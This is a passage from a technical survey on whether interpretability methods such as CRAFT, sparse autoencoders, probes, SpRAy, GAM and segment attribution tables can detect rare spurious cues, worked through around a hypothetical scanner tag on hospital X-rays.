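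CRAFT also works with pieces of images, which makes a localised cue easier to detect. Suppose the software cuts each X-ray into nine equal pieces and averages the activations over each piece. A tag that fits inside one piece affects that piece's average nine times as much as it would affect the whole image's average. The error it removes there is 81 (9²) times as large, but only one of the nine pieces contains the tag, so the net gain is a factor of nine. A pattern that fills the whole image gains nothing, so the tag would remove about 1/22 as much error as the pattern in 2,000 images, instead of 1/200. Averaging also allows a tag to count as the same concept wherever it appears, which was impossible with average pixel maps.

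After extracting the concepts, CRAFT measures their importance without derivatives. It multiplies the amount of each concept in an image by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the resulting output variation that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others. This avoids the problem of flat derivatives because the random numbers can reduce a concept from its full amount to almost nothing. However, scaling a concept has no effect on an image that doesn't contain it. If the software averages the index over the class, the average can't exceed the share of images that contain the concept, which for the tag is 0.01 among the 1,000 images reported as diseased. ACE's TCAV scores don't have this limit, but ACE only scores concepts that its clustering keeps.

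Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people understand a biased network. Participants studied a network's decisions on huskies and wolves, then predicted its answers for new pictures. Those who saw CRAFT's explanations were correct about 94% of the time on average, compared with 62% for those who saw no explanation and 71% for those who saw ACE's. On a harder task, involving a network's mistakes on two kinds of fox, none of the methods helped, and CRAFT's users did slightly worse than those who saw no explanation. The husky result shows that a short list of concepts can reveal a bias that affects many images, but the study did not test a cue that affects only a few.

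### Concept scores for single images

Fel and colleagues (2023) calculate an importance score for every concept in every image, so that users can see which concept contributed most to each decision. They divide a concept's importance for a class into two parts, prevalence and reliability. Prevalence is how often the concept is the most important one in an image, rather than how often it is present. Reliability is the network's average accuracy on the images where that concept is the most important one.

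For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A pile of round yellow objects was the most important in far fewer, and the network classified only 40% of those correctly. Class-level scores would rank the peel first and would not show that the network often fails on the piles. The researchers also plotted each image according to its concept scores, so that images classified for similar reasons lie close together, much as other methods group heatmaps. The plots showed that the network had mistaken an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

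This approach could make the scanner tag easy to spot if the tag had an entry in the list. Among the 1,000 X-rays reported as diseased, the tag's average contribution would be only 0.05, but it would be the most important concept in ten of them. If those ten patients were healthy, the tag's reliability would be zero. A user who sorted the concepts by reliability would see the tag immediately, but sorting by prevalence would put it at the bottom.

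The choice of images can reverse the result. Among patients who have the disease, the tag pushes the network towards the right answer, so its reliability could be 100%, and it would look like one of the best concepts in the list. Reliability reveals a spurious cue only if the cue leads to a wrong answer on some of the images.

If the tag isn't one of the concepts, the scores for single images can't show it. The software would explain the ten decisions using other concepts, and the reconstruction would leave out the tag's effect. Users could look for that effect by running the reconstructed activations through the rest of the network and opening the images whose output changes most. This would fail if the reconstruction were so poor that the output changed as much for many other images.

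### Benchmarks with planted cues

Researchers usually don't know which concepts a real network uses, so it is hard to tell whether a method has missed one. *CENDRe* (2026) therefore trains networks on synthetic signals, where the researchers know the locations of the patterns that distinguish the classes. A method scores well if its concepts match these patterns and it ranks those concepts above unrelated ones. These scores are reliable only if the network uses every pattern, and it may not. If the network ignored one, a method that correctly left it out would score lower.

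*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) presents a benchmark that trains classifiers on recordings with a planted background sound. It first checks whether the classifier learned this shortcut, which requires significantly better performance on test recordings with the sound than on recordings without it. If the classifier did, an explanation method succeeds only if it produces a concept that matches the planted sound. This check makes the test fairer, although a method that looks for recurring concepts could still miss a sound that occurs in only a handful of recordings.

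*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how common the cue is by adding a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of 10%. It trains a separate classifier at each level and measures reliance on the block as the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on images where the block is as common as in training. It then checks whether the concept scores rise and fall with this difference.

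The lowest level above zero is 10%, which is 100 times the prevalence of the scanner tag. Adding a 0.1% level would not be enough to test rare cues, because the measure of reliance is based on accuracy, and a block in so few validation images could hardly change accuracy. The researchers would have to add the block to every validation image instead, as Yang and colleagues did with their patterns.

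## Feature dictionaries learned from language models

A list of 25 concepts is too short to include the scanner tag, but researchers who study language models build lists with millions of entries, called dictionaries. A dictionary that long could in principle include a concept that appears in only one text in a thousand, without anyone having to name it in advance.

Suppose the hospital also uses a language model to read written X-ray reports and estimate the probability of disease. Its evaluation sample has 10,000 reports of 500 tokens each. Ten of the reports contain a scanner code, which is a single token and raises the model's log-odds of disease by 5. The code therefore makes up one in 500,000 tokens.

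### Rebuilding activations from a few entries

A language model produces a list of activations for each token it reads. Individual units are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that overlaps only slightly with the others.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find these directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the company Anthropic. For the activations x of one token, the autoencoder first calculates how active each dictionary entry is:

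fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Each entry also has a direction dᵢ. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding up these directions in proportion to the entries' activity:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training adjusts wᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ],

where E is the average over the tokens in the training text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second puts a price λ on activity, which keeps most entries at zero for any one token. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could avoid this price by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

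The loss determines how much an entry for the scanner code would be worth. Suppose the code appears in a fraction p of tokens and moves the activations by a distance s, in a direction at right angles to everything else. Without an entry, it adds ps² to the loss. With an entry, the best level of activity is s − λ/2, and the loss falls by

p(s − λ/2)².

As in shorter concept lists, the code competes with other signals for a place, and its effect on the output isn't considered. The penalty also makes it harder for weak signals to get an entry. If s is below λ/2, an entry increases the penalty by more than it reduces the reconstruction error.

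### Sparsity and rarity

Sparsity means that few dictionary entries are active on a given token. A concept or entry is rare if it occurs on few tokens, so a sparse dictionary can have entries that aren't rare. For example, if a dictionary has 100 entries and five are active on each token, an entry is active on 5% of tokens on average.

The size of a dictionary and the number of entries active per token determine how often the average entry is active. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 12 million entries were in use, and fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, so the average entry was active on fewer than one token in 40,000. But the penalty only limits how many entries are active at once. It does not reward covering unusual concepts, and leaving out an entry for the scanner code even reduces the penalty slightly, because one fewer entry is active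 on ten tokens.

### How common a concept must be to get an entry

The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. To find missing concepts, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a prompt that named a concept and took the five entries most active on the last token. A language model described what each entry responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

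Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. The researchers also checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had entries, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries (those in use). Templeton and colleagues conclude that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live entries.

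By this rule, a dictionary trained on text like the hospital's reports would need about 500,000 live entries to have a 50% chance of including the scanner code. The smallest of the three dictionaries had twice that. But researchers usually train dictionaries on general text, where such a code would be far rarer.

Language models can learn cues that are rarer still. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, 0.00016% of the training text, to teach their largest model to respond to a phrase. If each document had 500 tokens and contained the phrase once, the phrase occurred about three times per billion tokens. A dictionary would then need roughly 300 million live entries for an even chance of including it, about 25 times as many as the largest dictionary by Templeton and colleagues had. This estimate is rough because Templeton and colleagues tested only concepts that a single, fairly unambiguous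 word can express, and a planted phrase might move the activations further than the name of a fruit or a city does.

Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the dictionaries' training data or Sonnet's mattered. They trained the dictionaries on text much like Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one dataset was also rare in the other. The distinction matters in practice because a hospital can choose the text for a dictionary much more easily than it can retrain a language model.

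It is also hard to tell an entry that is rarely active from a useless one. Templeton and colleagues classed an entry as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of entries in the largest dictionary met this definition. But an entry for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would look dead in about 99% of such samples, even if it worked perfectly.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) derive the same dependence on frequency from the loss in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. If all concepts are equally strong and their directions are orthogonal, a growing dictionary adds them from most to least frequent.

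Some common concepts could take up more than one dictionary entry. If a concept varies along two dimensions, like a position on a circle, a dictionary can divide the circle among dozens of entries that each cover a short arc. When each extra arc keeps lowering the loss, adding another may lower it more than covering a rare concept would. In a simulation with one such concept, a dictionary with 100 million entries covered only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real language models. In their tests, the problem disappeared when the concept also varied in strength, because extra arcs soon stopped helping.

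### Concepts without an entry

A concept without its own entry may fall under a broader one. Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven more specific ones in the largest. If the dictionary is too small, the scanner code might fall under an entry for equipment names that is active in 3,000 reports. That entry's average effect would mostly reflect the 2,990 reports without the code.

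Several broader entries can also combine to represent one concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City. The scanner code might appear as a combination of "hospital equipment" and "letter followed by a digit", and neither entry would look suspicious by itself.

Anything the entries fail to capture remains in the reconstruction error. Each of the three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, which could include the scanner code.

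Searching for a missing concept can turn up a misleading match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the study in which purple underparts had no entry, still paired that label with the closest entry. None of the four bird photographs retrieved for that match showed purple underparts. The same study found that larger dictionaries had higher matching scores even when untrained, because more random entries give more chances of a coincidental match. If ten reports contain a scanner code, some entries in a dictionary of millions could easily match them by chance.

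### A test with known frequencies

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. The rarest direction appeared in about three samples in a million and the most common in about 6% of samples. The researchers trained four recent designs of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 entries, enough for one per direction.

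All four explained about 71% of the variance, which normally counts as a fairly good reconstruction. But three found only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all of the directions they found were among the most common, so a dictionary can miss a rare direction even when it has room for it.

Rarity doesn't explain all of these failures. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, but the three weaker designs still found almost none. The clearest evidence that rarity matters is TopK's drop from 99.9% to 43% when some directions were rarer than others, since the number of directions and the average number active per sample stayed the same.

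Korznikov and colleagues also compared fully trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. The partly random versions did about as well as the fully trained ones on a standard test of how interpretable the entries are (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own concepts, even the common ones.

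### Dictionaries for a chosen subject

If a dictionary's ability to represent a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training text, researchers can raise that frequency by choosing different text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start with a few examples from a subject, search a large collection for similar texts, and continue training a general dictionary on the results. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. The resulting dictionary represented more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on the whole collection.

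They also changed how the loss combines examples. If Lᵢ is the loss on example i in a batch of N, the tilted loss is

(1/t) · log[ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ) ].

When t is close to 0, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 6. The average is 1.005, but with t = 10 the tilted loss is about 5.3, so training concentrates on the one example. In a small test on a model of children's stories, tilting reduced the error on rare words and slightly increased the average error. The dictionary entries also became broader, which made them better for detecting concepts but worse for making precise changes to the model. Tilting would also give a garbled sentence that is hard to rebuild just as much weight as a rare concept with the same loss.

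Muhamed and colleagues tested the physics-style retrieval, without tilting, on a classifier with a spurious cue. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, its accuracy for the worst group (for example, male nurses) was only 24.4%. Removing the dictionary entries most responsible for its use of gender raised this to 76.0% with a general dictionary and 88.5% with a specialised one.

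The advantage nearly disappeared when they retrained the classifier after removing the entries, with 89.0% for the general dictionary and 89.5% for the specialised one. But when they cut the general dictionary to an eighth of its size, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 57.1%, compared with 88.5% when they specialised the smaller dictionary first. Missing entries can therefore prevent a repair, and well-chosen text can restore many of them. However, gender was present throughout the training biographies, and the researchers used labels for it to decide which entries to remove, so the test did not cover rare or unknown cues.

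The hospital could use this method without knowing about the scanner code. It could use a few X-ray reports as examples and train the dictionary on many more, which would make the code more common than in general text. But if it trained only on its own 10,000 reports, the code would still appear just ten times in each pass through the data. The researchers say that poor or unrepresentative examples could make a specialised dictionary miss relevant concepts. This would happen if the examples came from a department whose scanners don't print the code.

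### Comparisons with simpler methods

Someone who already has a few reports with the code could skip the dictionary and train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a dictionary improves probes. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and compared probes built on dictionary entries with five standard kinds built on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B, another Google model. Each dictionary probe used the 16 or 128 entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

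For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with the dictionary probes among the candidates and once without. The difference measures how much someone would gain from having a dictionary available. This comparison is fairer than choosing the best dictionary after seeing the test results.

On average, the dictionaries gave no meaningful improvement with 2 to 1,024 training examples, or when one class made up between 5% and 95% of the data. They did no better when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when test texts differed from training texts. The result for small training sets applies fairly directly to a hospital with ten examples of the code. The result for unbalanced classes is less relevant, because 5% is 50 times the share of reports with the code.

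Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training examples. Ordinary probes did better than sparse autoencoders, and the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

Defenders of dictionaries reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that dictionaries are for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, including spurious cues, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an online summary of Kantamneni and colleagues' results, likewise says the results matter little to someone who wants only to discover features. The commenter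 also says it was unfair to use one layer of the model for all the tasks, because a concept might have a few clear dictionary entries at a different layer.

The reply is reasonable for the scanner code, since the hospital doesn't know about it. Kantamneni and colleagues made a discovery of this kind. One task was to separate text by ChatGPT from text by people, and a dictionary entry that did this fairly well responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers then checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. But they later found that an ordinary probe would have led them to the same cue, because it also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

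This cue was common, so an ordinary probe could find it. A rare cue might have little influence on a probe trained to recognise disease, because the probe combines all the signals it uses into one direction. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary has a theoretical advantage, since it can separate many signals of differing importance. If the scanner code had its own entry, it would stay separate from the common signs of disease, but rare cues are the least likely to have their own entries.

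Even then, someone would have to find the entry among millions. Ranking entries by average activity would put the code's entry near the bottom. Templeton and colleagues instead switched off entries in individual texts and measured how much the output changed. The entries with the largest effects were often not the most active ones. If the hospital did this for every report and ranked entries by their largest effect, the code's entry would be near the top.

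### Names taken from the strongest examples

Dictionary entries come without names. To name an entry, a person or a language model usually looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues, for example, illustrated entries with excerpts from the top 20 texts.

This can hide a second trigger. Suppose an entry is active in 1,000 reports that mention portable equipment and ten that contain the scanner code. If the code activates the entry less strongly than the equipment does, the top 20 may include no reports with the code. Even if both activate it equally strongly, all 20 will be about portable equipment 82% of the time. When a report with the code is included, it will probably look like a mistake. The entry gets the name "portable equipment", and anyone who later sees it raise the estimated risk of disease may find that sensible.

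Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before sparse autoencoders became popular. They studied single units of BERT, an early language model from Google, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora, those that activated one unit most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same unit were about events on particular dates, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

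The researchers asked annotators to look for patterns in groups of ten sentences without telling them how the groups had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups that activated a unit most strongly, but only 14% of random groups. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Someone who used only one collection would usually have found a clear pattern and had no reason to look for another.

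Bolukbasi and colleagues give several causes. BERT's activations for the four collections lie in mostly separate regions, so the sentences that activate a unit most strongly come from a different region in each collection. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction look like a meaningful group. Random directions produced patterns as often as real units did. Annotators also contributed, since some saw patterns far more readily than others.

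These results apply only partly to dictionary entries, because sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the meanings that a single unit combines. Templeton and colleagues found that random entries from their dictionaries were easier to interpret than random units. They also asked a language model to rate about 1,000 texts for each of four entries chosen for their clear meanings. Strong activations matched the entries' names well, but weaker ones were less specific. The entry for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions.

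*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most activations of this entry have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the name gives "a false sense of security". In defence, Templeton and colleagues argue that the strongest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. This may be true of a typical entry, but later layers can respond to a combination of entries. For example, a moderately active "portable equipment" entry could matter a great deal when it occurs with a certain letter and number.

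Descriptions of entries can be wrong in other ways. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that recognised Italian subjects almost perfectly but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another entry, described as "mentions of living rooms", responded to the English phrase but not to the French one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets. The scanner code might be common in the emergency department's reports, in which case many of the top 20 texts for "portable equipment" could contain it. Reports from a different hospital might show nothing unusual, so the check works only if someone happens to choose a source that contains the code.

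## Grouping explanations to find minority strategies

If the hospital made a heatmap for each of its 10,000 X-rays, ten would have the same bright spot where the scanner tag is. Averaging mixes those ten heatmaps with 9,990 others. Several methods instead sort the individual explanations into groups, so that someone could see the ten together. How useful these methods are for finding rare cues depends on how small a group they can form and how much the user must already know.

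### How spectral relevance analysis works

The best-known of these methods is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to discover that a network recognised aeroplanes by the blue padding around the photographs. SpRAy starts with a heatmap for each image. The researchers made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output f(x) among the pixels so that

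Σₚ Rₚ = f(x),

where Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p. LRP starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. If unit i contributes zᵢⱼ to unit j in the next layer, it receives a proportional share of that unit's relevance:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) Rⱼ,

where the inner sum runs over all units m that feed unit j.

The software then shrinks each heatmap to a 20-by-20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell, which makes the later steps faster and more reliable. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

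Next, the software links each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if heatmap i is among the k nearest neighbours of heatmap j, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. Let W be the table of these values, and let D be a table with each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is

L = D − W.

An eigenvector of L assigns a number uᵢ to each heatmap. If the squares of these numbers add up to 1, the matching eigenvalue is

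λ = Σ (uᵢ − uⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. The eigenvalue is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If the heatmaps form two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number without any linked pair differing. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of completely separate groups.

Real groups usually have some links between them, so their eigenvalues are small rather than zero. The software sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest, and a sudden jump, called an eigengap, suggests how many groups there are. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised form of L, which adjusts for the number of links each heatmap has and makes datasets of different sizes comparable.

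Finally, the software represents each heatmap by its entries in the first few eigenvectors and groups the heatmaps by applying an ordinary clustering method to those entries. A person then looks at the images in each group and works out what they have in common. Nobody has to name a cue in advance, but the user makes the final decision on how many groups to look for.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the Fisher vector classifier that relied on the source tag in horse photographs. They found four strategies. One group of heatmaps focused on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag. When they ran the same analysis on the photographs themselves, they found only one dense group. The heatmaps revealed the tag because they show what the classifier used, while the photographs differ in many ways that don't affect its answer.

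This is good evidence that SpRAy can reveal a cue nobody suspected. However, about 20% of the horse photographs had the tag, so the cue was not rare within the class.

### Ten tagged X-rays in the graph

An eigenvalue depends mainly on how well separated a group is. If the ten tagged X-rays were linked only to each other, they would produce an eigenvalue of zero, as would a separate group of 5,000. This is an advantage over the mean absolute Shapley value, which shrinks as the cue becomes rarer.

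But the ten tagged images can form a separate group only if k is small enough. Suppose k is 20. Each tagged image has only nine other tagged images to link to, so at least 11 of its 20 links, or 55%, lead to untagged images. In a well-separated group, the share of links leading outside would be close to zero. The clustering step would probably absorb the tagged images into one or more larger groups.

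A completely separate group needs at least k + 1 members. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed a standard recommendation and set k to the logarithm of the number of images. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, so the ten tagged images are just enough to form a group of their own. If the hospital analysed only the 1,000 images that the network classifies as diseased, k would be 7 and a separate group would need eight images. For a million images, k would be 14 and the minimum would be 15. In principle, SpRAy can therefore find a group that makes up a tiny fraction of a large dataset.

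A smaller neighbourhood can split the heatmaps into too many groups. With k = 5, any six heatmaps that are closest to one another, such as those for six X-rays of the same patient, can form a separate group. Large groups can also break up because each heatmap has too few links to hold them together. Each extra group adds another small eigenvalue, which makes the eigengap harder to see and gives people more groups to inspect.

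Giving the links different weights makes a large k less harmful. Delzer and Bender describe a version that weights each link by

exp(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance between two heatmaps and σ is a setting that the user chooses. Suppose k is 20, the tagged heatmaps are a distance σ from each other, and their untagged neighbours are 3σ away. The internal links then have a weight of 0.61 and the outside links 0.011. The share of the group's link weight that leads outside falls from 55% to about 2%. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw little difference when they used distances in place of simple links, but a cue in a fifth of the images is much less likely to run out of neighbours.

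These calculations assume that the tagged heatmaps are one another's nearest neighbours, which depends on the cue's effect size. Suppose the tag has a relevance of 5, split equally between two cells of the 20-by-20 grid. This adds 12.5 (2 × 2.5²) to the squared distance between a tagged and an untagged heatmap. If any two heatmaps also typically differ by 0.1 in each of the 400 cells, the squared distance is about 4 between two tagged heatmaps and 16.5 between a tagged and an untagged one, so the tagged heatmaps are clearly closest to one another. But if the typical difference per cell is 0.5, the squared distances are 100 and 112.5. Many of the 9,990 untagged heatmaps could then, by chance, be closer to a tagged heatmap than the other tagged ones are.

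The tag's position matters too. Hinns and Martens object that SpRAy compares where the relevance is, not what is there, so a watermark whose position varies would probably produce several clusters. The horse photographs support this, since the source tag formed one group for portrait images and another for landscape images. If the ten scanner tags were spread over four corners, the largest group might have only three images. That group could separate completely only with k = 2, a setting that would break up almost everything else.

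Users can partly avoid this problem by using relevance scores from a hidden layer, as Delzer and Bender did. In a convolutional network, each channel of a hidden layer responds to the same pattern everywhere in the image. Adding up a channel's relevance over all positions can therefore give tags in different corners similar scores, as long as the layer has channels that respond to the tag.

### A test with groups of ten

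Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on small groups whose members they knew. They used five collections of images, each with two classes and one cue:

- In Squares, the class is the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- In Smiling, the class is whether a celebrity is smiling, and the cue is how opaque an added watermark is.
- In Blond, the class is whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the cue is the person's gender.
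- In Camelyon17, the class is whether tissue contains breast cancer, and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- In Follicles, the class is the maturity of an ovarian follicle, and the cue is its size.

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 500 images per class. In the symmetric version, all but ten images in each class (98%) followed the usual link between cue and class. In the asymmetric version, only one class had ten exceptions, and the other was evenly divided. They left Follicles unchanged, and its smallest group had more than 100 images. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and used SpRAy to label the images by cue.

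Delzer and Bender got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. SpRAy failed on both versions of Blond and one version of Smiling, and on symmetric Camelyon17 it worked for only one class. The table shows every group of ten for which they report a result. The numbers in the last column are their accuracy percentages multiplied by the group sizes.

| Dataset | True group of ten | Images SpRAy put in the group | Correct images |
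|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square, bright background | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling | Not smiling, opaque watermark | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling | Smiling, faint watermark | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancer, less usual hospital | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer, less usual hospital | 11 | 9 |

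Ten images can therefore be enough for SpRAy to detect a strategy. Even in the worst of these cases, it grouped six of the ten together, though with 24 other images. But each set of ten made up 2% of its class, while the tagged X-rays make up only 0.1% of the hospital's sample, or 1% of the images reported as diseased.

SpRAy also performed poorly on some larger groups. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the healthy tissue came equally from both hospitals, but only 71% and 65% of the labels in the two groups were correct, when random labels would give 50%. In the smallest group in Follicles, 63% were correct. SpRAy did better on the group of ten, even though it had fewer images. Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy is reliable only when the cue is simple and the heatmaps separate clearly.

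They were surprised by the poor result for the watermark, since SpRAy's original success was finding a similar mark. One likely reason for the poor result is that every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The scanner tag should be easier to find in this respect, because it is either present or absent.

A more serious problem for the hospital is that the good results required a lot of work and prior knowledge. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the images in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. Before that, they tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and kinds of plot. A middle layer gave the clearest groups for Squares, but layers near the output usually worked better for the other datasets. Because they knew the cue, they could tell when a setting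 had worked. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue, or didn't know there was one, could get the same results. The hospital wouldn't know the cue, so it couldn't tell which of its dozens of plots to trust.

However, some of SpRAy's failures look more promising to someone searching for unknown cues. In symmetric Camelyon17, it picked out a few images with a black bar across part of the picture, all showing healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender treat the bar as a distraction because they were looking for the colour cast. But a rare mark found in only one class is much more like the scanner tag than a colour cast is. In Blond, SpRAy grouped people by background colour, which may also have been linked to the class by accident. The researchers didn't test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background, so it is unclear whether SpRAy had found real shortcuts. Adding the bar to other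 images could have shown whether the network relied on it.

### Grouping inputs by their most important features

SpRAy works on heatmaps, but many networks receive named features such as age or blood pressure. For these networks, Ibrahim and colleagues developed global attribution mapping (GAM), which groups inputs whose features rank similarly by attribution.

GAM first converts each input's attribution scores into shares of their absolute total. Suppose feature i has a share aᵢ for one input and bᵢ for another. The distance between the inputs is

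Σ vᵢvⱼ, with vᵢ = aᵢbᵢ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of features that the two inputs rank in opposite orders. GAM then looks for K inputs to serve as centres, so that the total distance from every input to its nearest centre is as small as possible. For each group, it reports the attribution shares of the central input and the fraction of inputs in the group.

The user chooses K. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest starting with the value that has the best silhouette score, which compares the similarity of inputs within groups with their similarity across groups. In one test, only feature A was useful for 75% of the inputs and only feature B for the other 25%, and GAM reported groups of 72% and 28%. In another, GAM sorted 1,000 predictions about poisonous mushrooms into three groups. The smallest group held 15% of the predictions, which is the smallest share in the published results and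 150 times the prevalence of the scanner tag.

GAM has no minimum group size, so a group could consist of a single input. But the ten tagged X-rays would get their own group only if separating them reduced the total distance more than splitting the other 9,990 images further.

The distance formula makes this unlikely, because a feature has little weight unless it matters for both inputs. Suppose four ordinary features have absolute scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in every image, and the tag scores about 5 where it is present and 0.005 elsewhere. The tag's share is 83% in a tagged image and 0.5% in an untagged one, so its weight is only 0.004, and the two images are about 0.0002 apart. Two untagged images are about 0.014 apart if their top two features have swapped places, so GAM would treat this unimportant swap as about 70 times as large as the difference made by the tag.

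Ibrahim and colleagues also offer a distance based on Spearman's rank correlation, which squares each feature's change in rank. It does better, but the tagged image is still only half as far from an ordinary image as the swapped one is. Adding up the differences between the shares would put the tagged image about eight times as far away as the swapped one. The test with features A and B could not show this weakness because, with only two features, any two inputs that rank them in the same order have a distance of zero.

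The group sizes also depend on the attribution scores. When the researchers switched to integrated gradients, another attribution method, the group that relied on feature A contained only 610 of 2,000 inputs, although A was the useful feature for at least 1,000. A reported share of 15% or 28% is therefore an estimate that can change with the attribution method.

### Grouping image parts by name

A third approach groups parts of images rather than whole images. Hinns and Martens propose segment attribution tables, in which software divides each image into named parts, such as "mane", "eyes" or "watermark", and records the average attribution per pixel in each part. It then combines the results for all parts with the same name. This method avoids SpRAy's problem with cues that change position between images, because a watermark gets the same name in any corner.

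Hinns and Martens combine the scores in two ways. Absolute aggregation averages a part's score over all images, counting it as zero where the part doesn't appear, while relative aggregation averages only over the images that contain it. Suppose the scanner tag appears in one image in 1,000 with an attribution of 0.025 per pixel, and the lungs appear in every image with 0.0002 per pixel. Absolute aggregation gives the tag 0.000025, an eighth of the lungs' score, while relative aggregation gives it 0.025, 125 times the lungs' score.

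Relative aggregation can therefore reveal a cue that appears in only one image, but one faulty heatmap can also put an irrelevant part at the top. Hinns and Martens reduce this risk by printing the number of images beside each relative result. Users can then see both how often a part appears and how much it matters when it does, as they can with the separate figures for a concept's prevalence and reliability. However, their main diagrams use absolute aggregation, which Hinns and Martens acknowledge can hide rare cases.

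The main limitation is that the segmentation software has to recognise the tag as a separate part. If it treats the tag as background, the table can't show it. In their tests on animals and vehicles, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts of each class, then edited the lists. For the test with watermarked zebras, they replaced "neck" with "watermark". The software can also choose parts without a list, but then a small tag has to pass its confidence threshold.

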